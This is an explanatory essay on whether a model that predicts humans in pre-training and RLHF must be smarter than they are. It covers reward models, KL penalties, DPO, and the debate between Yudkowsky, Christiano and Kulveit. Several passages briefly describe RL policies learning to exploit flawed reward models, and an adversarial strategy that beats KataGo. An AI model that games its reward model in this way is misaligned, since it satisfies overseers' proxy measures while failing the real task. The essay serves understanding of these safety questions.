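# Does human modelling in RLHF require the model to be smarter than the humans it models?

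## What the question asks and how RLHF works

Large language models are programs that write text, built in two broad phases. In pre-training, the first and usually larger phase, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of human-written text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training covers everything after that, and its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly.

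Both phases fit a model to people, which raises the question of whether people also limit what it can do. One view is that a model trained on human text and judgments will level off at about human ability. The opposite view is that a model that predicts people accurately must already be more capable than they are, so post-training only has to bring out that ability.

In March 2023 FAR AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay discusses plans for controlling AI in which one model supervises another, and what happens when the supervised model can exploit the supervisor's mistakes. It treats imitating people as one of the safer ways to train a model, but one that "maxes out at around human performance". A footnote allows for modest gains above that level, because a model can average out the noise in the examples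 it copies and a capable model might generalise a bit beyond them.

Adam Gleave, who heads FAR AI, developed this point later that year in the comments under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. He suggested that RLHF would need less and less data as models grew, because it only had to locate a task that the network could already do. But developers want models that greatly outperform people, and he thought the base model would not help with that, since its performance stops at that of the best humans in its training data. The missing ability would have to come from many more steps of reinforcement learning. Collecting fresh human judgments for all those steps would cost too much, so developers would rely on the model that predicts the judgments, and the model being trained would learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

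A commenter doubted the premise, replying that a model probably has to be smarter than the people who generated its training data to model them "sufficiently well". The commenter said that RLHF as then practised "just elicits a particular persona" (a character the model can write as, with its own traits, knowledge and manner) and teaches no new abilities. The commenter expected that to be enough to reach superhuman capabilities.

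Gleave and the commenter disagreed less than this suggests. In 2023, both thought of RLHF mainly as a way of finding something the base model already contained, but they disagreed about how much it contained. The answer matters for safety because a short run of reinforcement learning leaves little room for exploiting a flawed supervisor. A short run is enough if the commenter is right, but a long one is needed if Gleave is. The remark doesn't settle the question, since it is two hedged sentences in a thread about another subject and includes no argument. The best-known argument for its premise is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, that predicting human text is harder than being a human.

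### Text authors and raters

The commenter was writing about the text authors, the people who generated the training data. In RLHF, the human feedback comes from raters, who compare the model's answers, and the second model learns to predict their choices. Taken literally, then, "human modelling in RLHF" means modelling raters, and the commenter made no claim about them.

Text authors far outnumber raters and include leading specialists in most fields that have a literature. Raters are often contractors and may know little about the subject of a given answer. A base model has to predict what an author will write, token by token, out of a vast number of possibilities. Predicting a rater means predicting which of two finished answers the rater will pick, and random guessing is right half the time.

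Text authors and raters also play different parts in the argument. The model is supposed to have overtaken the text authors, while raters are a possible bottleneck because they may fail to recognise an answer better than any they could have given. Filan (2024) introduces *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview on this problem, by noting that people have long seen difficulties with RLHF once models are smarter than the humans giving feedback. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an essay arguing that it is not, accepts that a system trained with RLHF could be much stronger than a human, but adds that it can improve further only as far as the intelligence of the feedback process allows. One can therefore believe that a model can overtake the text authors and still expect RLHF to stall.

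### The stages of training, with one prompt

Suppose someone asks a model, "Is 1,001 a prime number?" It is not, because 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, but it looks prime, and plenty of people would answer wrongly.

In pre-training the model reads text from left to right and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the loss

loss = − Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

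summed over the whole body of text. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If three in ten of the people who write an answer after this question write "yes", the best prediction is "yes" with probability 0.3. A base model that knows the factors of 1,001 perfectly well still does best on its training task by giving the wrong answer 30% of the time. It may not answer at all, because in a list of quiz questions the likeliest continuation is another quiz question. The slides of a course at Stanford (2026) put the gap as "Language modeling ≠ assisting users", and list instruction fine-tuning and optimisation for human preferences as the first two parts of the remedy.

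Fine-tuning on example answers keeps the same loss but uses different text. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer that a person wrote in the manner of a helpful assistant. After thousands of these examples, the model responds to the question about 1,001 with an answer. The model is still trained to imitate, but now it imitates a small group of chosen writers. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that in May 2023, while many groups struggled to reproduce RLHF in the open, most models labelled "aligned" had had only this kind of fine-tuning.

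In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. For example, if the prompt asks whether 1,001 is prime, answer a might be "No, 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13" and answer b might be "Yes, 1,001 is prime, because no small number divides it". Raters are asked for a preference because, as *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024) reports, giving each answer a numerical score directly did not work, whereas pairwise preferences were easy to collect and did work.

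From many such choices developers train the reward model, which gives any answer a a score r(a) for its prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the correct answer scores 2.0 and the wrong one 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a rater picks the correct answer is about 82%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score does not change them. The formula also does not include which answer is true. If raters are in a hurry and six in ten of them pick the confident wrong answer, the best-fitting scores put that answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

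Last comes the reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the model that writes the answers, starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second term holds the policy near its starting point, the reference model. The whole objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y an answer that the policy π writes, and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model seldom gives. The number β sets the price of moving away.

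RLHF needs the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024), a measure of what looks good to raters rather than of whether the problem has been solved. He added that developers cannot run RLHF for long before the policy learns to exploit the reward model.

For a fixed prompt the objective has an exact solution:

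π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. If the reference model gives the correct answer about 1,001 with probability 0.3 and the wrong one with 0.7, then scores of 2.0 and 0.5 with β = 0.5 raise the correct answer to about 90%. A stiffer penalty of β = 1.5 raises it only to 54%. With the hurried raters, at β = 0.5, the correct answer falls from 30% to 16%. The knowledge was in the model all along, and the training pushed it down because the raters preferred something else.

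This solution is the mathematical basis for the idea that RLHF elicits answers the model could already give. It reweights the reference model's answers, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero. In practice a language model gives every string some tiny probability, so no answer is strictly ruled out. To make an answer with a probability of one in a trillion as likely as a common one, the gap in their scores divided by β has to be about 28. But the algorithm learns only from answers that the policy writes, and the policy will hardly ever write that one. The practical limit is therefore the effective support, the set of answers that a model produces often enough to turn up within a feasible number of samples.

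The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so RLHF may still teach the model something. Rewarding the policy for trying small divisors on 1,001 may make it better at 1,003 (17 × 59), where the reference model almost always failed. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds in this way.

Best-of-N sampling provides some evidence that RLHF elicits abilities the model already has. It draws N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2022 result by Gao and colleagues that this performs about as well as reinforcement learning while staying closer to the base model, although it takes too much computation when N is large. Choosing among a model's answers teaches it nothing, so where best-of-N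 sampling does as well as RLHF, the gain from RLHF can be explained without any new ability. The result covers the tasks, models and usual amounts of training of 2022, which fall some way short of what Gleave was worried about.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from May 2023, achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can fit the policy directly to the raters' choices. As *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute* explains, β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO still models the raters, but does so inside the policy. Gleave's hunch in the 2023 thread was that DPO would hide the problem of exploited rewards rather than remove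 it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, for example by comparing a final answer with a known one or by running tests on code. If the question were whether 1,001 is prime, the checker would reward "not prime" regardless of what a rater thought of the wording, so this training does not model a rater.

### The argument in three steps

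The commenter's reply can now be taken apart into claims that evidence can bear on separately.

1. Predicting people well requires exceeding them.
2. RLHF elicits abilities that the base model already has, and does not teach new ones.
3. Elicitation is therefore enough to reach superhuman ability.

The claim about prediction concerns pre-training and the people who wrote the training text. It depends heavily on what counts as predicting "well". No actual base model predicts perfectly, and a claim that holds for a perfect predictor may not apply to one that is merely good. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this distinction. It says that training an AI to predict humans is enough "in principle" for it to surpass them, but that whether current architectures,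 training methods and data are enough is a separate question.

The claim about elicitation concerns post-training, and a hypothesis called the persona selection model makes it more specific. It proposes that post-training mostly selects one of the characters a base model has learned to write as. Even if the claim is false, superhuman ability might still be possible, because reinforcement learning might supply what pre-training had not. In that case, Gleave would be right about the route to superhuman ability, and his worry about long training against a flawed reward model would still apply.

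Even if both claims are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because "smarter" can mean better at a task or better at predicting the people who do it. Either ability can exist without the other. A tennis fan may predict where a professional will serve without being able to serve. An experienced teacher can predict which pupils will mistakenly call 1,001 prime, partly from knowing more arithmetic than they do and partly from knowing the mistakes children make, which doesn't improve the teacher's own arithmetic.

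The two skills are closer for language models than for the tennis fan, because a model that samples from its prediction of what an expert will write produces expert writing. A perfect predictor of a chess champion's moves would play exactly as well as the champion. Any further ability it used to make its predictions would not show in its ordinary output, which matches what the people it predicts would produce. To reach that ability, post-training has to elicit a persona more able than anyone who wrote the training text, which contains no examples of how such a person writes. Gleave's position is easiest to defend here, since he was talking about the base model's performance, while the commenter was talking about the abilities the model must have internally.

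### What "superhuman" is measured against

The exchange also left "superhuman" undefined, and the word can mean at least three things. A model may be better than the raters who judge it. That can be a low standard, which a model can meet in law or medicine by writing like a competent professional. It may be better than the best single author on the task, which is the limit Gleave meant when he wrote of the best humans in the training data. Or it may be better than the best human experts, which can be a higher standard because experts do not write down everything they can do, and some of the best have written very little.

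Breadth alone meets only the lowest of these standards. A model that wrote about hearts as well as the best cardiologist and about tax as well as the best tax lawyer would know more than any living person, but it would not outperform either specialist at their own work.

Beating the best experts shows that a program is better than them only in the situations tested. KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is stronger than the top professionals. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes a program that beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 94 games out of 100, after training with 8% of the computing power used to train that version. The winning strategy lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones that the opponent can capture. It is simple enough for a human to learn, and in 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, defeated KataGo.

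It is also hard to tell when a language model has outperformed the people it imitates. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five mechanisms by which an imitator could in theory do this, but reports little evidence of it happening. He suggests this is partly because many benchmarks treat human labels as the correct answers. On such a benchmark, a model loses a point when it is right and the labeller was wrong.

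## Arguments about whether predicting a person is harder than being one

The best-known defence of the claim that predicting people well requires being smarter than they are is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023). Yudkowsky was responding to the common assumption that a model trained on human text could become no smarter than the people who wrote it. He asks readers to imagine predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, and to consider whether doing so would take more intelligence than the smartest of its writers had.

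### Yudkowsky's examples

Predicting a text can take far more work than writing it, because the author may have done the steps in a different order from the one on the page. Yudkowsky imagines a list somewhere on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves, such as "10,403, 101, 103". Whoever wrote the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is quick even when the primes are enormous. For a model that reads from left to right, the product comes first, and the model has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. Nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long, and Yudkowsky does not expect GPT to manage it.

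Yudkowsky's next example uses hash functions, which turn text into a short string that is quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If a web page lists each hash before the text that produced it, predicting the text requires reversing the hash. Writing a convincing page of this kind is much easier, because the writer can choose the texts first and then compute their hashes. Yudkowsky uses this to distinguish prediction from the task of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied that the distinction fails for a GAN that has to continue a given text, because it would also be given the hash first. He considers continuing text as a GAN even harder than ordinary next-token prediction.

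Other text reports facts that its writers did not work out for themselves. Researchers run an experiment and write down what happened, so a model that correctly predicts the results section of their paper has predicted something about nature that they had to learn by experiment. News stories are similar, since perhaps nobody was clever enough to foresee the events they report. These examples show that the writers' intelligence doesn't set the ceiling for a model that predicts their text, because the text also depends on what happened in the world. The results may still be unpredictable, since some depend on chance or on facts that appear nowhere in the text the model has seen.

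Yudkowsky also points to text that people spent hours or days polishing. GPT-4 has to predict each token of it in one pass through its layers, which he guesses takes about 200 sequential steps. A person may spend an hour writing the verses for a rap battle, and training rewards the model for predicting them as it reads. The model therefore has a tighter time limit than the author. This handicap is smaller than it sounds, though, because the model makes a new pass for every token and can build on the author's finished words up to that point.

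The example most relevant to RLHF is about predicting mistakes. A person needs no special ability to make an error, but an observer has to know that person very well to predict which error they will make. Yudkowsky compares the observer to an actress who plays the person on stage and reproduces the errors on purpose. Her performance is full of mistakes, but that doesn't show that she is equally error-prone. If a language model is like the actress, its ordinary output doesn't show everything it can do, and post-training might bring out the rest.

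Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who is asked to make up words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" is easy, but he argues that a mind would have to be extraordinarily capable to give "mongo" a probability of 20% after hearing the first three words and perhaps reading the speaker's entire social media history. He says that GPTs are not at this level, but calls it "naked mathematical truth" that their training task is harder than being a human. He concludes that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

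### How much of the loss skill can remove

The training loss makes the dispute more exact. Suppose that a person continues a certain text with y with probability p(y), and that the model gives y the probability q(y). The model's average loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = − Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here H(p) = − Σ p(y) log p(y) is the entropy of the person's choice, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is given what the model has seen. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) is the divergence used as a penalty in RLHF, here measured from the person to the model. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) state the same identity for whole sequences of tokens in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*.

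Suppose two chess players, Ann and Bob, face a long series of positions that each offer one good move and one tempting blunder. Both blunder in 20% of the positions. Ann always sees the good move, but her attention sometimes lapses at random and she plays the blunder. Bob overlooks backward knight moves, so he blunders exactly when his opponent's winning reply is a backward knight move, which happens in one position out of five.

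| What the predictor knows | Loss on Ann (nats) | Loss on Bob (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about chess or the player | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Which move is good, and the 20% error rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Also which positions Bob gets wrong | 0.50 | 0 |

Ann's entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50 nats, and no predictor, however intelligent, can get its loss below that unless it can foresee her lapses. Bob's entropy is zero, so all the loss on him is divergence, which a good enough predictor can remove. Someone who recognises only half of the positions in which Bob will blunder still gets the loss down to 0.31. Chess skill without knowledge of the player can make predictions worse. A grandmaster who gives Ann a 99% chance of finding the good move has a loss of 0.93, which is higher than that of a predictor who knows nothing.

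Suppose Ann sees the good move in every position of a game but carelessly plays it in only four out of five. The best predictor of Ann also has to identify the good move every time. If it samples moves from its own probabilities, it blunders as often as she does, but if it always plays the most probable move, it never blunders. Predicting a careless person can therefore produce a better player than that person, but only by removing the carelessness.

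There are two ways to predict Bob perfectly. One is to find the good move, notice that only a backward knight move refutes the blunder, and conclude that Bob will miss it. This predictor is a better player than Bob and resembles Yudkowsky's actress. The other way is to reproduce Bob's reasoning, ignoring backward knight moves as he does, and choose the move that then looks best. This predicts all of Bob's moves, including the blunders, without identifying them as blunders, and it takes no more skill than Bob has. Both predictors have a loss of zero, so one cannot tell from the loss which method a model has learned.

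Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made this objection in his reply to the essay. He wrote that the easiest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to emulate the process that causes them. He compared predicting his own random errors to predicting lottery numbers. A system with limited resources would seldom predict either kind of error in the way Yudkowsky describes.

Programs can predict people's errors by using knowledge those people lack, at least when they are designed to do so. *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) describes a model of human chess that gives a probability to every possible move, based on the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and a few parameters for the player's skill. The programs know far more chess than most of the players, and their evaluations help predict the players' mistakes. But the model's designer chose that method,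 whereas a language model learns whichever method lowers its loss most easily.

### Limited predictors

Kulveit also objected more broadly that the essay replaces GPT, which is moderately hard to understand, with an imaginary mind that is far harder to understand. A mind that could foresee "mongo" would, he said, need so much data and computation that it is only a thought experiment. A more modest superintelligence would recognise a list of made-up words and spend its effort elsewhere. He argued that people and language models both have to ration limited computation to reduce their prediction errors, so knowing what a loss function rewards in principle is little help in predicting what a system will learn.

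Kulveit also rejected the comparison between GPT's task and being human. Brains predict what the senses will deliver next, and that task has no upper limit either. To analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, a friend of his had needed a mental model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Predicting sensory input perfectly would mean understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a similar parallel with predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain organises itself by constantly predicting its sensory input. If both tasks are limitless, calling one harder doesn't tell us anything about the systems that perform them. Kulveit thinks people and GPTs differ in the data they predict and in how their cognition is built and limited.

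Christiano accepted that a model trained on prediction would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but objected that GPT was nowhere near that limit. When another commenter asked why a task's difficulty should matter only in the limit, he compared prediction to a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a method that protects much internet traffic. Playing this game perfectly requires breaking RSA, which in a sense makes it much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that ignores the encrypted move and plays at random still wins a third of its games, and no one would find it impressive just because perfect play is so hard.

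The encrypted message determines the opponent's move, so the entropy term of the loss is zero. A predictor that cannot decrypt the message has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, all of it from the divergence term. Enough intelligence could in theory remove this loss, but no feasible amount of training will.

Factoring works in much the same way. A product of two primes determines the primes, but a model that cannot factor the product cannot use that fact. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a simple artificial dataset that models predict better in one direction than in the other, and they relate the difference to the hardness of factoring. Yudkowsky's first example shows that a model can keep lowering its loss by becoming more capable than the text's author, but if the primes are large enough, training brings the model hardly any closer to the minimum loss.

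*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) formally analyses predictors with limited computation. Standard entropy assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper replaces it with time-bounded entropy, which counts as random whatever the observer cannot predict with the computation it has. For example, a strong pseudorandom generator turns a short secret seed into a long string of digits. To an unlimited observer, the string contains no more information than the seed. An observer that lacks the seed and has only a feasible amount of time can do no better than guess each digit at random. By this measure, the factors of a very large product are as random to a language model as Ann's lapses are.

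Christiano also thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss on next-token prediction is probably much easier than doing what humans do as well as they do it. Yudkowsky's examples don't count against this, because they all concern the difficulty of the part of the task that GPT-4 had not mastered.

A model's loss doesn't show how much further it could be reduced. One of the English models that Papadopoulos and colleagues trained reached a loss of 2.88 nats per token. Part of that is entropy, which comes from choices nobody could have foreseen, and the rest is divergence, which a better model could reduce. The loss alone doesn't give the proportions, so the model could be close to the best possible prediction of the people who wrote the text or far from it.

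### Cleverness for prediction or by prediction

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would write, or *by* predicting what a human would write. The loss function does not settle this. In the first case, the thinking happens inside the network and the predicted words are its result. In the second, the model has learned to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when a person takes them.

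To tell the two apart, he proposed asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then to predict the words of a human who reasons step by step about the same story. If it forecasts better when it writes out the reasoning, a significant part of its ability comes from copying human steps. In 2023 he thought that direct prediction could use a great deal of tacit knowledge that people lack, while written reasoning had other advantages and seemed to him the most useful approach for most economically valuable tasks.

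This distinction matters for the argument that RLHF only has to elicit a persona. If a model became clever in order to predict people, it has abilities that its ordinary output doesn't show, and a suitable persona might bring them out. If it became clever by copying the steps in human reasoning, its ordinary output already shows most of its ability, which should level off near the quality of the reasoning it copies. Such a model might still surpass the people it copies by taking those steps faster or by combining steps from different fields.

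Christiano expected that a perfect predictor would have almost no use for copied steps. He also expected AI to transform the world well before any model came close to perfect prediction, so he considered the question empirical.

### Human chess and text that gives the outcome first

To make the question more concrete, a commenter called titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained to predict the next move in every chess game between humans, excluding games in which someone cheated with a chess program. At its best, the model might understand the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, at the top of his form, which would take a brilliant grasp of chess. Titotal argued that Stockfish, a program built to win, would still beat the model easily, because the model would have learned to play as humans do.

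A model that perfectly predicts Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, and plays by sampling from its predictions, plays as well as he does by definition. Its play doesn't show how much chess it knows, since it may know more than Carlsen and still play his moves.

Tom Shlomi replied that the cap depends on the order of the text. He accepted that a predictor will end up no better than the process it predicts if each cause comes before its effect in the text. But texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. Chess files, for example, commonly put the result in a header above the moves. Someone could train a good enough predictor on such files, start a new file with a White win in the header, and let the model fill in White's moves. Shlomi thought this could produce superhuman play.

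Bayes' rule shows what the header does:

P(move | White wins) = P(move) · P(White wins | move) / P(White wins)

Suppose humans playing White choose the natural move in 70% of games and win 40% of those, and choose an odd-looking move in the other 30% and win 80% of those. White then wins 52% of all games, and the odd-looking move occurs in 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.52, or 46%, of those wins. A header recording a White win therefore raises the probability of the better move from 30% to 46%, and it has a similar effect on every later move. A good predictor also treats the header as evidence that White is a strong player.

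The formula has the same form as the exact solution for RLHF and the same limitation, since a move that no human would consider keeps a probability of zero. The header also records success against human opponents, so part of its effect may be to make the model predict that Black will blunder. Shlomi was right that the order of the text can remove the cap, but experiments would have to show how far above human play this takes a model. In his answer, titotal conceded that a future GPT might beat the best human by matching the pattern of a winning game, but he maintained that it would still be matching patterns in human games and would use its computation far less efficiently than Stockfish.

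In Shlomi's other, more extreme example, a text lists the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs, so a perfect predictor has to find inputs that produce a given output. It could then solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check, including factoring and many planning and design problems. Shlomi said GPT-9 would almost certainly not be able to do this. He blamed the limits of architectures and training rather than the loss function.

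*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a model's total loss is the same for any fixed token order, provided that the model captures the conditional probabilities accurately. Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the 81 products of two single digits, written in the form 3 × 4 = 12. From left to right, each factor adds ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, to the loss, and the product adds nothing if the predictor can multiply. From right to left, the loss is spread differently over the digits, but the total is still 4.4 nats. The order does change how much work the predictor has to do, but this matters only if its computation is limited.

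Ordinary prose is only slightly harder to predict backwards than forwards. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained identical models to predict text in each direction, the backward model's loss was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. The gap grew when the models were given more context, and it was much smaller in very small models. This is only indirect evidence about Shlomi's point, because a text that gives an outcome before its causes is not the same as a text read backwards. But it suggests that reversing cause and effect throughout a text makes the average token only slightly harder to predict, even if the order matters much more for a list of primes.

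Finzi and colleagues go further than Shlomi, arguing that a predictor may learn more structure than the process behind the data contains, even when the data appear in causal order. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Patterns emerge that move across the grid and interact in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power can apply the rules to every cell, but one without enough power to do this does better to learn the kinds of pattern and how they behave, none of which is stated in the rules. This undermines the general principle that a model imitating a process can learn nothing beyond what the process contains. Applying the argument to people takes some care, because the game's rules are much simpler than the patterns they produce, while a human author is more complicated than the text.

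### Predicting someone stronger

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) discusses Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they had to give up knowing its moves in advance.

A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, the online reference site where Yudkowsky developed this idea, objected that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its computations with pencil and paper. This would work, but the person would be running Deep Blue by hand, and the person and paper together would play as well as the machine.

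This argument shows only that a language model that predicts an expert's exact words writes at least as well as the expert, while the commenter in the FAR AI thread needed the model to be better. Being hard to predict also doesn't show that an agent is more competent than its observer. Yudkowsky notes that a less competent agent can be hard to predict because it searches for solutions in unfamiliar places. He adds that in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, a human who knows the basic strategy can match a perfect player.

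The argument also depends heavily on the word "exactly". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a novice who has no idea where Deep Blue will move and gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. These probabilities are well calibrated, since events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, but a player who drew moves at random from them would be hopeless. The novice's loss is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which a better predictor could reduce considerably. The novice is calibrated just by being honest about their uncertainty, but sampling from their predictions would produce good play only if those predictions had a low divergence from a strong player's.

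Commenters on Yudkowsky's older post *expected creative surprises* discussed cases between the novice and the exact predictor. Yudkowsky had described a player that draws its moves from his own guesses about what Kasparov would play, and said it would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov never would. One commenter proposed asking Kasparov for the probabilities of his own moves, and expected the resulting player to be extremely strong. Another thought its occasional slips would still make it lose to the real Kasparov. On either view, the player's strength depends on how good the predictions are.

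Predicting the outcome of a person's actions can take far less skill than predicting each action. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky could only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he could find himself, so his guess would be the same for both. He could still predict with some confidence that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't know the route through a strange city can be sure that a friend will drive them to the airport.

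A reward model also predicts something coarse, which is a person's choice between two options. Suppose a chess master has to say which of two moves is better, and a beginner has to predict the answer. If one of the moves gives away the queen in 60 pairs out of 100, a beginner who can spot this gets those 60 right. Guessing at random on the other 40 brings the expected total to 80. The same beginner would lose every game against the master, because playing well requires finding a good move among dozens at every turn. When both moves are good and the master prefers one for subtle reasons, the beginner can only guess.

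How hard it is to predict a rater therefore depends on which answers the rater compares. When one answer is plainly worse, a simple cue may be enough to predict the rater's choice, and the predictor need not be able to write either answer. Yudkowsky's examples rely on the enormous number of ways a text can continue, so they lend little support to the idea that a reward model must be smarter than its raters.

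### The version that survives

Readers disagreed about what Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* claimed. One commenter defended it as an argument about incentives, saying that the training objective keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches human level. A critic did not dispute that claim, but insisted that the essay's sentence about "naked mathematical truth" makes an invalid comparison between two tasks. A reviewer also wrote that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task, and that Yudkowsky had retreated to this claim in the comments.

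The decomposition of the loss supports the version about incentives. As long as the divergence is above zero, better prediction lowers the loss, even after the model matches the people who wrote the text. Christiano and Kulveit both agreed with this. The conclusion corrects a real mistake, though it may sound weak. One commenter on the essay reported that skilled engineers at Google had told him neural networks must level off at human intelligence because the internet is human-level, and that the example of the hashes changed their minds. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a later post, makes the same correction and says its author was confused about this for a long time.

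The incentive is also spread across every token, because the loss counts them all equally, as another commenter, Ward A, pointed out. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care about the name of the country, but an equal improvement in predicting "rainy" or "capital" lowers the loss just as much. Ward A believed that GPT-2, a model from 2019, was already better than humans at predicting almost all text except the small part that people work hardest at, such as the answers to mathematics tests, and took this as a sign that human tests underestimate language models. It is equally a reason to doubt that a superhuman loss brings superhuman mathematics, because a model can beat people at prediction by better estimating how often ordinary words appear.

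Prediction does not, in the limit, restrict a model to human-level ability, but no particular loss guarantees that a model has exceeded the people it predicts. A real model might surpass them early in one subject and never in another, depending on whether extra ability or closer imitation is the easier way to lower the loss. The commenter in the FAR AI thread said that a model must "probably" be smarter than the people it predicts to model them sufficiently well. That is an understatement for a perfect predictor of everything on the internet, which could factor huge numbers. For the models of 2023, it was a guess about what they had learned.

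## Proofs and experiments on models that imitate people

To test whether a model has surpassed the people it imitates, researchers need to know how skilled those people are. Nobody has a measure of skill for the people who write internet text, but chess sites rate every player, and a program can earn a rating by playing. Much of the evidence therefore comes from chess, and some comes from artificial datasets whose designers decide what each imitated "expert" knows.

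### Majority voting among the people imitated

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a definition of overtaking. Imagine k experts, where expert i answers question x with y with probability f_i(y|x). For each question in the training data, one expert picked at random supplies the answer. A reward function gives every answer a value, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a set of test questions. A model f̂ "transcends" its experts if

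R(f̂) > max R(f_i)

It has to do better than the best single expert, so beating the average one doesn't count.

The setting is generous to the model, which has unlimited data and can represent any function. Minimising the training loss gives it exactly the average of the experts' probabilities, f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x), and its reward is the average of theirs:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

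A model that samples from its own predictions scores, on average, the same as the average of the experts it imitates, so it cannot outperform the best of them. This supports what Gleave wrote about the base model's performance, at least where every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

Lowering the sampling temperature changes the result. A temperature of τ replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero the model always gives its most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it does so when it always gives its most likely answer. A low temperature in effect takes a majority vote among the experts, which helps when the vote picks the right answer.

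Suppose every player in the training data faces a position with five legal moves. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and spreads the errors evenly over the other four, so each bad move has a probability of 15%. The best move is then the most likely one, so a model that always plays the most likely move always chooses correctly. If the players instead all make the same blunder the other 60% of the time, the model always plays that blunder.

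| How often the model finds the best move | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread over four moves | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Everyone makes the same blunder | 40% | 31% | 0% |

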